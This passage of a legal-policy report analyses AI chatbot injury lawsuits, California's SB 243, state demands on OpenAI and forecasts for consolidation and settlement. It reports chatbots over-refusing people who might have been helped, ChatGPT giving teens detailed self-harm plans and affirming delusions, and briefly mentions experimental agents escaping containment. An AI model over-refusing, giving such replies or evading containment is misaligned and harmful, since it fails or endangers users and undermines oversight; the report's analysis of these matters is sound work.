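Negligence law requires reasonable care, and juries decide what that means one case at a time, so their verdicts give other companies little guidance. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, but it did not have to specify which default settings would have been reasonable, and another jury could disagree with its finding.

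If ChatGPT counts as a product, California law also allows a more demanding test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who proves that a design caused an injury can require the company to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI might then have to present evidence on how many people a feature such as memory helps and how many it harms.

Courts also consider industry custom when they decide whether a company was negligent. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution, so following custom is not a complete defense. A company that falls behind custom is even harder to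 defend. For example, a plaintiff can now question why a company doesn't estimate users' ages when OpenAI does.

Industry custom can also spread a precaution that nobody has shown to work. If four companies add break reminders, the fifth may look careless without them, even if users ignore every reminder. Consent judgments have a similar effect. They bind only the parties, but other states can ask for the same terms, and under Meta's, the states also get money if the company's rivals accept similar limits.

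Legislators can set clearer rules. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, with a definition broad enough that it probably includes ChatGPT. Megan Garcia campaigned for the bill, so her lawsuit may have influenced companies partly through the new law. Its main requirements are:

- Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
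- They must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.
- They must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- They must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

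SB 243 lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Complying with it does not protect a company from other claims, so the law sets only a minimum standard of care.

The annual reports will provide public numbers about AI safety that do not depend on who sues, but they will count referrals rather than injuries. A company could report more referrals because its users are in greater distress, because its software detects distress better, or because it shows a hotline number to everyone who mentions sadness.

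New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. California's governor signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using chatbots. He also signed AB 316, which stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously, and which could matter in cases about AI agents.

Insurers might eventually enforce standards as well. A fire insurer can charge less for a building with sprinklers because it knows roughly how many fires they prevent. Nobody knows how often chatbots injure people, so some insurers may refuse to cover the risk instead of pricing it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links coverage for AI agents to audits against its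 own safety standard.

An uninsured company has to pay for injuries itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. But no insurer checks its safeguards, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

### What the states want courts to order

The states suing OpenAI want changes to its products and to how it develops models, as well as money. Florida has asked a court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The eight states that sued in October want changes to how ChatGPT works. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are "aligned with human values." According to Xinhua's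 *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), only some of the legal demands include this request.

A court would have trouble enforcing such an order. Judges can punish a company for violating an injunction, so the company has to be able to tell what the injunction forbids. No accepted test exists for whether a model is aligned with human values. The phrase "models that can improve themselves" is also vague, because it might include any model that helps engineers write training code.

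The evidence also does not support this remedy well. A transcript of ChatGPT encouraging a delusion may justify an order about how the chatbot responds to delusional users, but it provides little evidence about the dangers of self-improving models. The Hugging Face attack is more relevant, since it involved experimental agents that OpenAI failed to contain. Even so, these are mainly consumer protection cases, and a judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents might only order it to stop making the misleading claims. The New Mexico judge refused to make Meta redesign its algorithms even after the state won at trial.

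A specific order would make outside checks easier to enforce. It could name an independent evaluator and require OpenAI to submit each new model for a fixed set of tests, including simulated conversations lasting several weeks. It could also state how many failures would delay a release. The evaluator would need the power to publish its results, or other companies and scientists would learn nothing from them.

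OpenAI responded to the suits by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry. That position benefits the company, but it is also reasonable, because an order against OpenAI alone could send teenagers to chatbots with weaker protections.

### Which harms get attention

Lawsuits may draw attention to the harms that are easiest to see and prove rather than the ones that matter most. The best evidence comes from Galasso and Luo's study of an FDA reporting system. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 kinds of medical device report many problems in summaries that it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way. Companies were more likely to face multidistrict litigation when public reports increased, but hidden reports made no difference. This may be partly because FDA rules kept deaths and some serious injuries out of the hidden system, leaving problems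 that were less worth suing over.

AI companies have concentrated on children. Five of the seven changes in the table are about minors, although most of the people in the first eight ChatGPT cases were adults. Trusted Contact is for adults, but it protects only those who sign up and find someone willing to take part. A man who is isolated and becoming paranoid seems unlikely to do either.

Small harms spread across many people seldom lead to lawsuits. If chatbots make hundreds of millions of people slightly lonelier, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests they might, the total harm could be large, but hardly anyone would sue.

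Some evidence also counts against the claim that lawsuits distort safety work. ChatGPT for Teens discourages users from depending on it emotionally or using it to avoid homework, and neither problem is likely to produce a huge verdict. The states' complaints also cover poor tax advice. In the device study, companies introduced no fewer products in areas unaffected by litigation, so the lawsuits do not seem to have taken resources from the rest of their work. A death is also much worse than a small increase in loneliness, so some extra attention to suicide is justified.

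### Refusing people who might have been helped

A user can sue a chatbot company over a harmful reply, but hardly anyone can sue over help they never received. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal people are talking to a chatbot. If the conversations continue, 30 people become safer and 10 come to harm. If the chatbot gives everyone a hotline number and stops, 15 become safer and none come to harm:

continuing: 30 − 10 = 20

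stopping: 15 − 0 = 15

With these invented numbers, continuing is better for users, at least if the harms and benefits are equally serious. A company worried about lawsuits would still prefer to stop, because the 10 people harmed might sue. If 20 people were harmed instead of 10, stopping would be better for users too.

A chatbot's refusal to talk resembles defensive medicine, but the doctors in Frakes and Gruber's study responded to liability by doing more tests, which mostly wasted money. The chatbot is more like a doctor who turns away risky patients, and the people it turns away may be the ones who most need help.

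OpenAI has acknowledged being too cautious at times. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. Three months later, in the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and preachy replies. *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* (Belanger, 2025) describes adult users' anger at the changes. ChatGPT also defaults to the teenage version when its age prediction is uncertain, so some adults have to submit a selfie to regain full access.

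These complaints show that the restrictions annoyed people, but not that they harmed anyone's health. There is also plenty of evidence that chatbots were not cautious enough. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an earlier test by a watchdog group, in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them about the risks but still gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

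A chatbot can answer questions it should refuse and also refuse questions it should answer. A study of three chatbots, published the day the Raines sued, found that they generally avoided the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, according to Ortutay (2025). The inconsistency predates the first ChatGPT injury suit, so such suits cannot have caused all of the unnecessary refusals.

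Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the biggest case of withdrawing a service completely. It affected roughly 2 million people, about 10% of the company's users. Meetali Jain, whose organization was suing the company, welcomed the ban but told Nolan that Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots. Some of these users may have been better off, but others may have lost a source of comfort or moved to a less careful competitor.

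## How AI harm claims are likely to be grouped, tried and settled

By October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of federal dockets and attorneys general's websites. Any forecast of how the claims will end therefore has to start from other mass litigation and adjust for what is different about AI. The probabilities in this section are this report's own judgments. The main ones are:

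| Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel creates an MDL for injury claims against OpenAI | End of 2027 | 45% |
| The Panel creates an MDL covering rival AI companies | End of 2027 | 10% |
| A jury reaches the first verdict in JCCP 5431 | End of 2029 | 50% |
| OpenAI settles the first test case there before a verdict | End of 2029 | 35% |
| OpenAI makes a global settlement of the private injury claims | End of 2030 | 35% |
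| OpenAI settles with a state and agrees to change its products | End of 2029 | 70% |
| Someone publishes a harm rate based on court-ordered data | End of 2030 | 4% |

### The request for a federal MDL

Hispanic PR Wire's *Potts Law Firm Asks Federal Panel to Consolidate Nationwide Artificial Intelligence Litigation* announced the request on October 5, 2026. The title could refer to claims against OpenAI alone or against the whole industry, and the difference greatly affects the firm's chances.

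The request came too late for the Panel's September session. The Panel's *Panel Orders* lists five new requests for that session, numbered up to MDL No. 3199. None concerns injuries from AI, so the Potts request is probably numbered 3200 or higher. The Panel's *Hearing Information* lists the next session as December 3 in New Orleans. It is unclear whether the judges heard the Potts request there, who opposed it, or whether they have ruled. If they heard it, a decision should come soon, since in 2025 the Panel met on December 4 and ruled on the video game addiction and Roblox requests on December 10 and 12. If they did not, the request will probably wait for the next session, usually in late January.

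Before the September session, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2026) told lawyers to be ready to explain what alternatives they had tried. Its examples were informal cooperation and transfers under Section 1404, which lets a judge send a single case to a more convenient federal court.

The number of cases and the defendant's attitude seem to affect whether suits are grouped. In an order on FindLaw, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to group five suits in four districts against the food company Huel, which opposed the request. In *ByHeart, Inc., Infant Formula Marketing, Sales Practices, and Products Liability Litigation*, the Panel grouped nineteen suits in twelve districts, and nobody who responded had objected. OpenAI supported grouping the California cases, but it might oppose an MDL if it expects one to attract thousands of new claims.

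The AI request may be closer to Huel's. The best-known federal injury suits against OpenAI are the three over the Florida State shooting. All three are in one court, and an MDL needs cases in at least two districts. Potts presumably knows of other federal suits, but most plaintiffs have chosen California's state courts, and Tech Justice Law filed its October suits there too. Those cases can usually stay there because, although a company sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, it generally can't when the suit is in its home state, and OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco.

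One way around this is a 2005 federal law that lets a defendant move the claims of 100 or more plaintiffs to federal court if the plaintiffs propose to try their cases together. In *Corber v. Xanodyne Pharmaceuticals* (2014), a federal appeals court held that asking for coordination in California can count as such a proposal. JCCP 5431 seems to be well short of 100 plaintiffs. Even if it grew that large and a defendant moved the cases to federal court, the Panel could not send them to an MDL unless a majority of the plaintiffs asked for it.

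The Panel granted 58% of the requests it ruled on in 2025. A figure of 45% seems better for OpenAI, because there seem to be few federal cases and because many of the plaintiffs are already in one California court. Some requests also never get a ruling. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation lists two from its 2025 sessions that lawyers withdrew or that became moot, so the chance of a ruling is about 90%. That gives

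0.90 × 0.45 ≈ 40%

and a second request after a refusal adds roughly 5 points.

An MDL covering rival companies is much less likely. The Panel called itself "typically hesitant to centralize litigation against multiple, competing defendants" when it refused the first video game request, according to FindLaw. Mondaq's *Product Liability Litigation and the 2025 Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation* found the same reluctance when the range of defendants and claims was hard to limit. Lawyers seem to have adapted by filing separate requests for each company. Mealey's *JPMDL Sets Date To Consider Whether To Centralize Defective Spinal Cord Device* (2026) describes a joint request covering Abbott and Boston Scientific, but by September the Panel's list had separate requests for Abbott and a third maker, Nevro.

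The best counterexample is the social media MDL, which covers four rivals. But many of the children in that litigation used several platforms and blamed them jointly, while most people suing over chatbots blame one product. There are also fewer federal cases left against OpenAI's rivals. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists three suits against Character.AI and Google in Colorado and New York from September 2025. Character.AI has since settled most of its cases and gone bankrupt. An MDL that names Microsoft alongside OpenAI would not count toward the 10%, because the two would be defending the same technology.

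If the Panel creates an MDL, the number of claims could grow quickly, since lawyers could file directly with its judge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *What you need to know about mass tort multidistrict litigation* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers file as many claims as possible without checking them, so settlements reflect the number of claims more than their merits. It cites the informal estimate that 20 to 30% of claims are unsupportable. Chatbot claims should be easier to check in one respect, because OpenAI's records can show whether someone used ChatGPT, how much and when, while Vioxx claimants had to look for old pharmacy records. It will still be hard to establish whether ChatGPT caused the person's illness.

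### The first trial in California

The first verdict in the social media litigation came 41 months after the Panel created the federal MDL. The coordination order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is dated February 3, 2026. If those cases took as long from that date, their first verdict would come in July 2029.

The ChatGPT cases could go faster. There are fewer of them, many concern a single model, and the Lanier Law Firm has already taken a similar case to a verdict. But the judge did not appoint lead lawyers until August 2026, and OpenAI can still ask him to dismiss the complaints. If he refuses, it can ask an appeals court to step in before trial, though such requests rarely succeed. California generally requires plaintiffs to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it, so the Raines would have until August 2030.

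A test case has about a 75% chance of coming up for trial by the end of 2029. The main risks are delay, a ruling that ends the claims early, and a settlement of the whole group.

OpenAI may then settle that case. Juries reached verdicts in the first test cases over Vioxx, Xarelto and 3M's earplugs. The first social media case in Los Angeles also ended in a verdict, but only against the two companies that had not settled. The first federal social media case settled completely. This list probably understates how often first cases settle, because cases that never went to trial are easier to forget. Character.AI settled five of its six federal cases before any trial.

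OpenAI would have strong reasons to settle with a family like the Raines. A jury would read a teenager's conversations about suicide, and company executives might have to testify in public. A family that wants a public trial may refuse, however, and OpenAI may want a verdict that discourages other suits. A reasonable guess is that 45% of such cases would settle, 5% would collapse for other reasons and 50% would reach a verdict. If the first case fell away, there would be about a 40% chance of another reaching a verdict before the end of 2029:

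first case reaches a verdict: 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 38%

a later case does so instead: 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 15%

The total is 53%, rounded to 50% in the table. The chance of a verdict by the end of 2028 is only about 30%.

OpenAI would have a real chance of winning. Plaintiffs won most of the earplug trials but only about a third of the Vioxx verdicts and none of the federal Xarelto ones. The first ChatGPT plaintiff to reach a verdict might have a 55% chance of winning something, since neither side is likely to take a hopeless case that far.

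A trial may cover more than one plaintiff. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a plaintiffs' lawyer wanted to try the second and third social media cases together, while Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different." A joint trial would cost less than two separate ones, but its verdicts would be less informative. Jurors who found one death especially upsetting might be more generous to the other plaintiff.

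### Settling the private claims

About 46% of the closed MDLs in Verisk's data ended in settlement. A global settlement with OpenAI by the end of 2030 is somewhat less likely, at 35%, partly because many of the cases may still be open then. OpenAI also faces only about 50 suits, so it could pay each family separately and avoid a public total. There is perhaps a 25% chance that it settles most of the cases this way instead.

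A company has the most reason to settle all claims at once when it knows roughly how many more people can sue. Merck knew this about Vioxx because it had taken the drug off the market. Meta doesn't know it about Instagram because teenagers are still using the app, which may be one reason it settled with the states before settling with individuals. OpenAI is somewhere in between, because ChatGPT is still gaining users but stopped offering GPT-4o in February 2026. Californians usually have two years to sue over an injury or death, with more time for children and for people who could not have discovered the cause, so most claims over GPT-4o should be known by early 2028. OpenAI could settle those claims and keep fighting suits over newer models.

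Such a settlement would probably pay according to a schedule, like the one for Vioxx. Payments might depend on the injury, the person's age, how long they had used ChatGPT, and whether a doctor had diagnosed them with a mental illness before they started.

### Settling with the states

The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled 34 months later. If the eight October suits take as long, they will settle in August 2029. Meta's deal came late in the case. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, the judge had already mostly denied both sides' requests to win without a trial and scheduled one with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her.

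OpenAI faces less pressure than Meta did. Newsroom America contrasts the eight states with the 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Of the eight, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general. But Florida, California and British Columbia have sued too, and Bernard and Hendrix think the Meta settlement may have encouraged states to go after other technology companies. The forecast requires a deal with only one state, and OpenAI will find many of the likely terms easy to meet because it already has parental controls, break reminders and age prediction. A 70% chance of a deal by the end of 2029 is therefore reasonable. The chance of a deal with at least 25 states by then is about 30%.

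A court-enforced promise to keep protections that already exist would still matter, because OpenAI could not quietly drop them. Regular checks by an outside auditor are also plausible, since Meta accepted them. Florida's request for third-party guardrails, which Law360 reported, might become a promise to have outsiders test each major release. A settlement is very unlikely (under 3%) to ban self-improving models, because OpenAI would resist a ban fiercely and the states' evidence is mostly about ChatGPT users.

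### Other forecasts

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, expects the strategy that changed social media to work against AI companies, which have fewer legal defenses. The forecast above is consistent with much of this, especially about the states. AI companies have a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta because their own models write the harmful messages. But Stan goes too far in treating the Section 230 question as already decided. Moen counted only one substantive ruling in the cases covered, *Garcia*, and it concerned product liability and free speech.

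The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Cigarette companies won or outlasted nearly all private suits for about four decades. Then the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. By then, scientists had known for more than 30 years that smoking caused lung cancer and roughly how much it raised the risk. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots and psychosis or suicide, so the states would have to rely on claims that OpenAI misled people. They could still win large penalties, but the chance of a settlement as large as tobacco's by 2030 is less than 1%.

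Others emphasize that the cases could fail early. The National Law Review counts at least four unsettled legal questions that will probably reach appeals courts before 2030. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would defeat the strict liability claims, but negligence claims could survive, as they did against Meta and YouTube, so the ruling would not necessarily be "dispositive" of the cases, as the National Law Review says. The chance that such rulings end most of the JCCP 5431 claims by the end of 2029 is about 8%. Cases about violence are at greater risk because of the foreseeability defense that Law360 reported, so the Florida State plaintiffs could lose while cases over suicides still go to trial.

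Arbitration has already halted one important case. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* reports that in April 2025 a Texas federal judge paused a suit by two families against Character.AI so that they could arbitrate. The families alleged that its chatbots had suggested that children kill their parents and had exposed children to sexual content. OpenAI's terms also require arbitration for most disputes with American users. But in California, a claim for wrongful death belongs to the surviving relatives, and an agreement the dead person signed does not usually bind them. People who survived a delusion lack this protection because they accepted the terms themselves. Arbitration is therefore unlikely (4%) to end most of the California cases, but it could leave deaths overrepresented relative to illnesses among the cases that stay in court.

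OpenAI is even less likely to interrupt the cases by filing for bankruptcy before 2030 (2%). It has far more money than Character.AI, and Johnson & Johnson's failed attempts show how hard it is for a solvent company to use bankruptcy this way. Smaller developers are much more likely to follow Character.AI into bankruptcy.

### New federal law

A new federal law could change the forecasts more than any court ruling. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in September 2026 to hold makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people injured by them sue the developers in federal court. If it passed and applied to injuries that predate it, many more plaintiffs might choose federal court, which would make multidistrict litigation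 (MDL) more likely.

By early December, Congress appeared to have passed neither a liability law nor a law blocking state injury claims. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November, in which Democrats will control both houses. Dick Durbin, one of the two senators who introduced the AI LEAD Act, is retiring. Any new law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The chance of a federal law by the end of 2028 that makes it substantially easier to sue AI companies over injuries is about 12%.

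A law that blocked most state injury claims is less likely, at 2%. Some people who do not want companies to face 50 sets of AI rules support preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A narrower law could override state chatbot rules without blocking the injury suits, because negligence law applies to every business, not just AI companies. Plaintiffs could no longer sue under laws such as California's SB 243, but the main claims in JCCP 5431 would survive.

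### Choices that would make the cases more informative

Only 27% of the bellwether programs that Helland and Yun studied chose any test cases at random. There is about a 25% chance that the California judge will do so. Random selection would be easier for him than for most MDL judges because he can try a case from any county. He could divide the plaintiffs into children who died, adults who died, and people who survived delusions, then draw two at random from each group.

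The small number of cases would help less than one might expect. In the earlier example of six random trials from 1,000 claims, the standard error was $187,000. If there were only 50 claims with the same average and spread, it would be

$187,000 × √((50 − 6) ÷ (50 − 1)) ≈ $177,000

Trying 20 of 50 cases would reduce it to about $80,000, but no court is likely to hold that many trials. Random selection would mainly stop the lawyers from choosing unusually good or bad cases.

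A random sample of ChatGPT logs would provide more information than trials. The copyright plaintiffs got 20 million conversations, so a judge has an example to follow. OpenAI could object more strongly on privacy grounds in the injury cases, because the most relevant conversations are about suicide and mental illness. California's constitution also protects privacy against companies as well as the government. But OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that harmful replies are rare while refusing to let anyone check. The chance that a court orders a random sample in an injury case by the end of 2029 is about 35%.

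Sampling whole users instead of single conversations would be manageable. If a tenth of users received at least one harmful reply in a year, a random sample of 10,000 people would measure that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. At 1,000 conversations each, the sample would contain 10 million conversations to screen, half as many as in the copyright sample. The judge could order OpenAI to preserve such a sample from the 21 months when GPT-4o was in ChatGPT, along with the model itself, and decide later who may see it. If the judge waited until shortly before trial, conversations that users deleted in the meantime could be lost.

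In federal court, the natural time to raise this would be the early conference under Rule 16.1, which JD Supra's *FRCP 16.1 Arrives* calls an "optional roadmap." California judges can make similar plans under their own rules.

A science panel chosen by both sides, whose findings would bind them, is the least likely of these reforms (5%). DuPont and the C8 plaintiffs agreed to one, but Bayer's proposal for Roundup failed. Each side would risk its whole case on the panel's answer. The C8 panel also worked for four times as long as GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT. A smaller version, in which a judge appoints an independent expert under California's Evidence Code, seems more realistic (perhaps 10%). The expert could supervise the log sample and report how often the model affirmed delusions or gave dangerous answers about suicide.

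A good log sample would be only the first step toward a published harm rate. The combined chance of all the steps is small:

court orders a useful sample: 35%

researchers link it to injuries and a suitable comparison group: 15%

a court or the parties allow publication: 60%

0.35 × 0.15 × 0.60 ≈ 3%

A study required by a state settlement could add about one more percentage point. A published rate of harmful replies is more plausible because it requires no medical records, and there is about a 12% chance that one will be published by the end of 2030.

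The states may have the best opportunity to make data public, because they can bargain for it without persuading a jury. In Minnesota's 1998 settlement, tobacco companies had to make millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers still use them. An agreement with OpenAI could require it to publish yearly figures on harmful replies, based on a random sample, with outside scientists checking the method. It could also require OpenAI to release some safety changes to randomly chosen users first and publish the results. Either requirement would cost OpenAI far less than Meta agreed to pay in its settlement, so states could plausibly get it by accepting slightly less money. But Meta's settlement contained no similar requirement, so the chance that a state gets public data of either kind from OpenAI by the end of 2029 is only about 15%.
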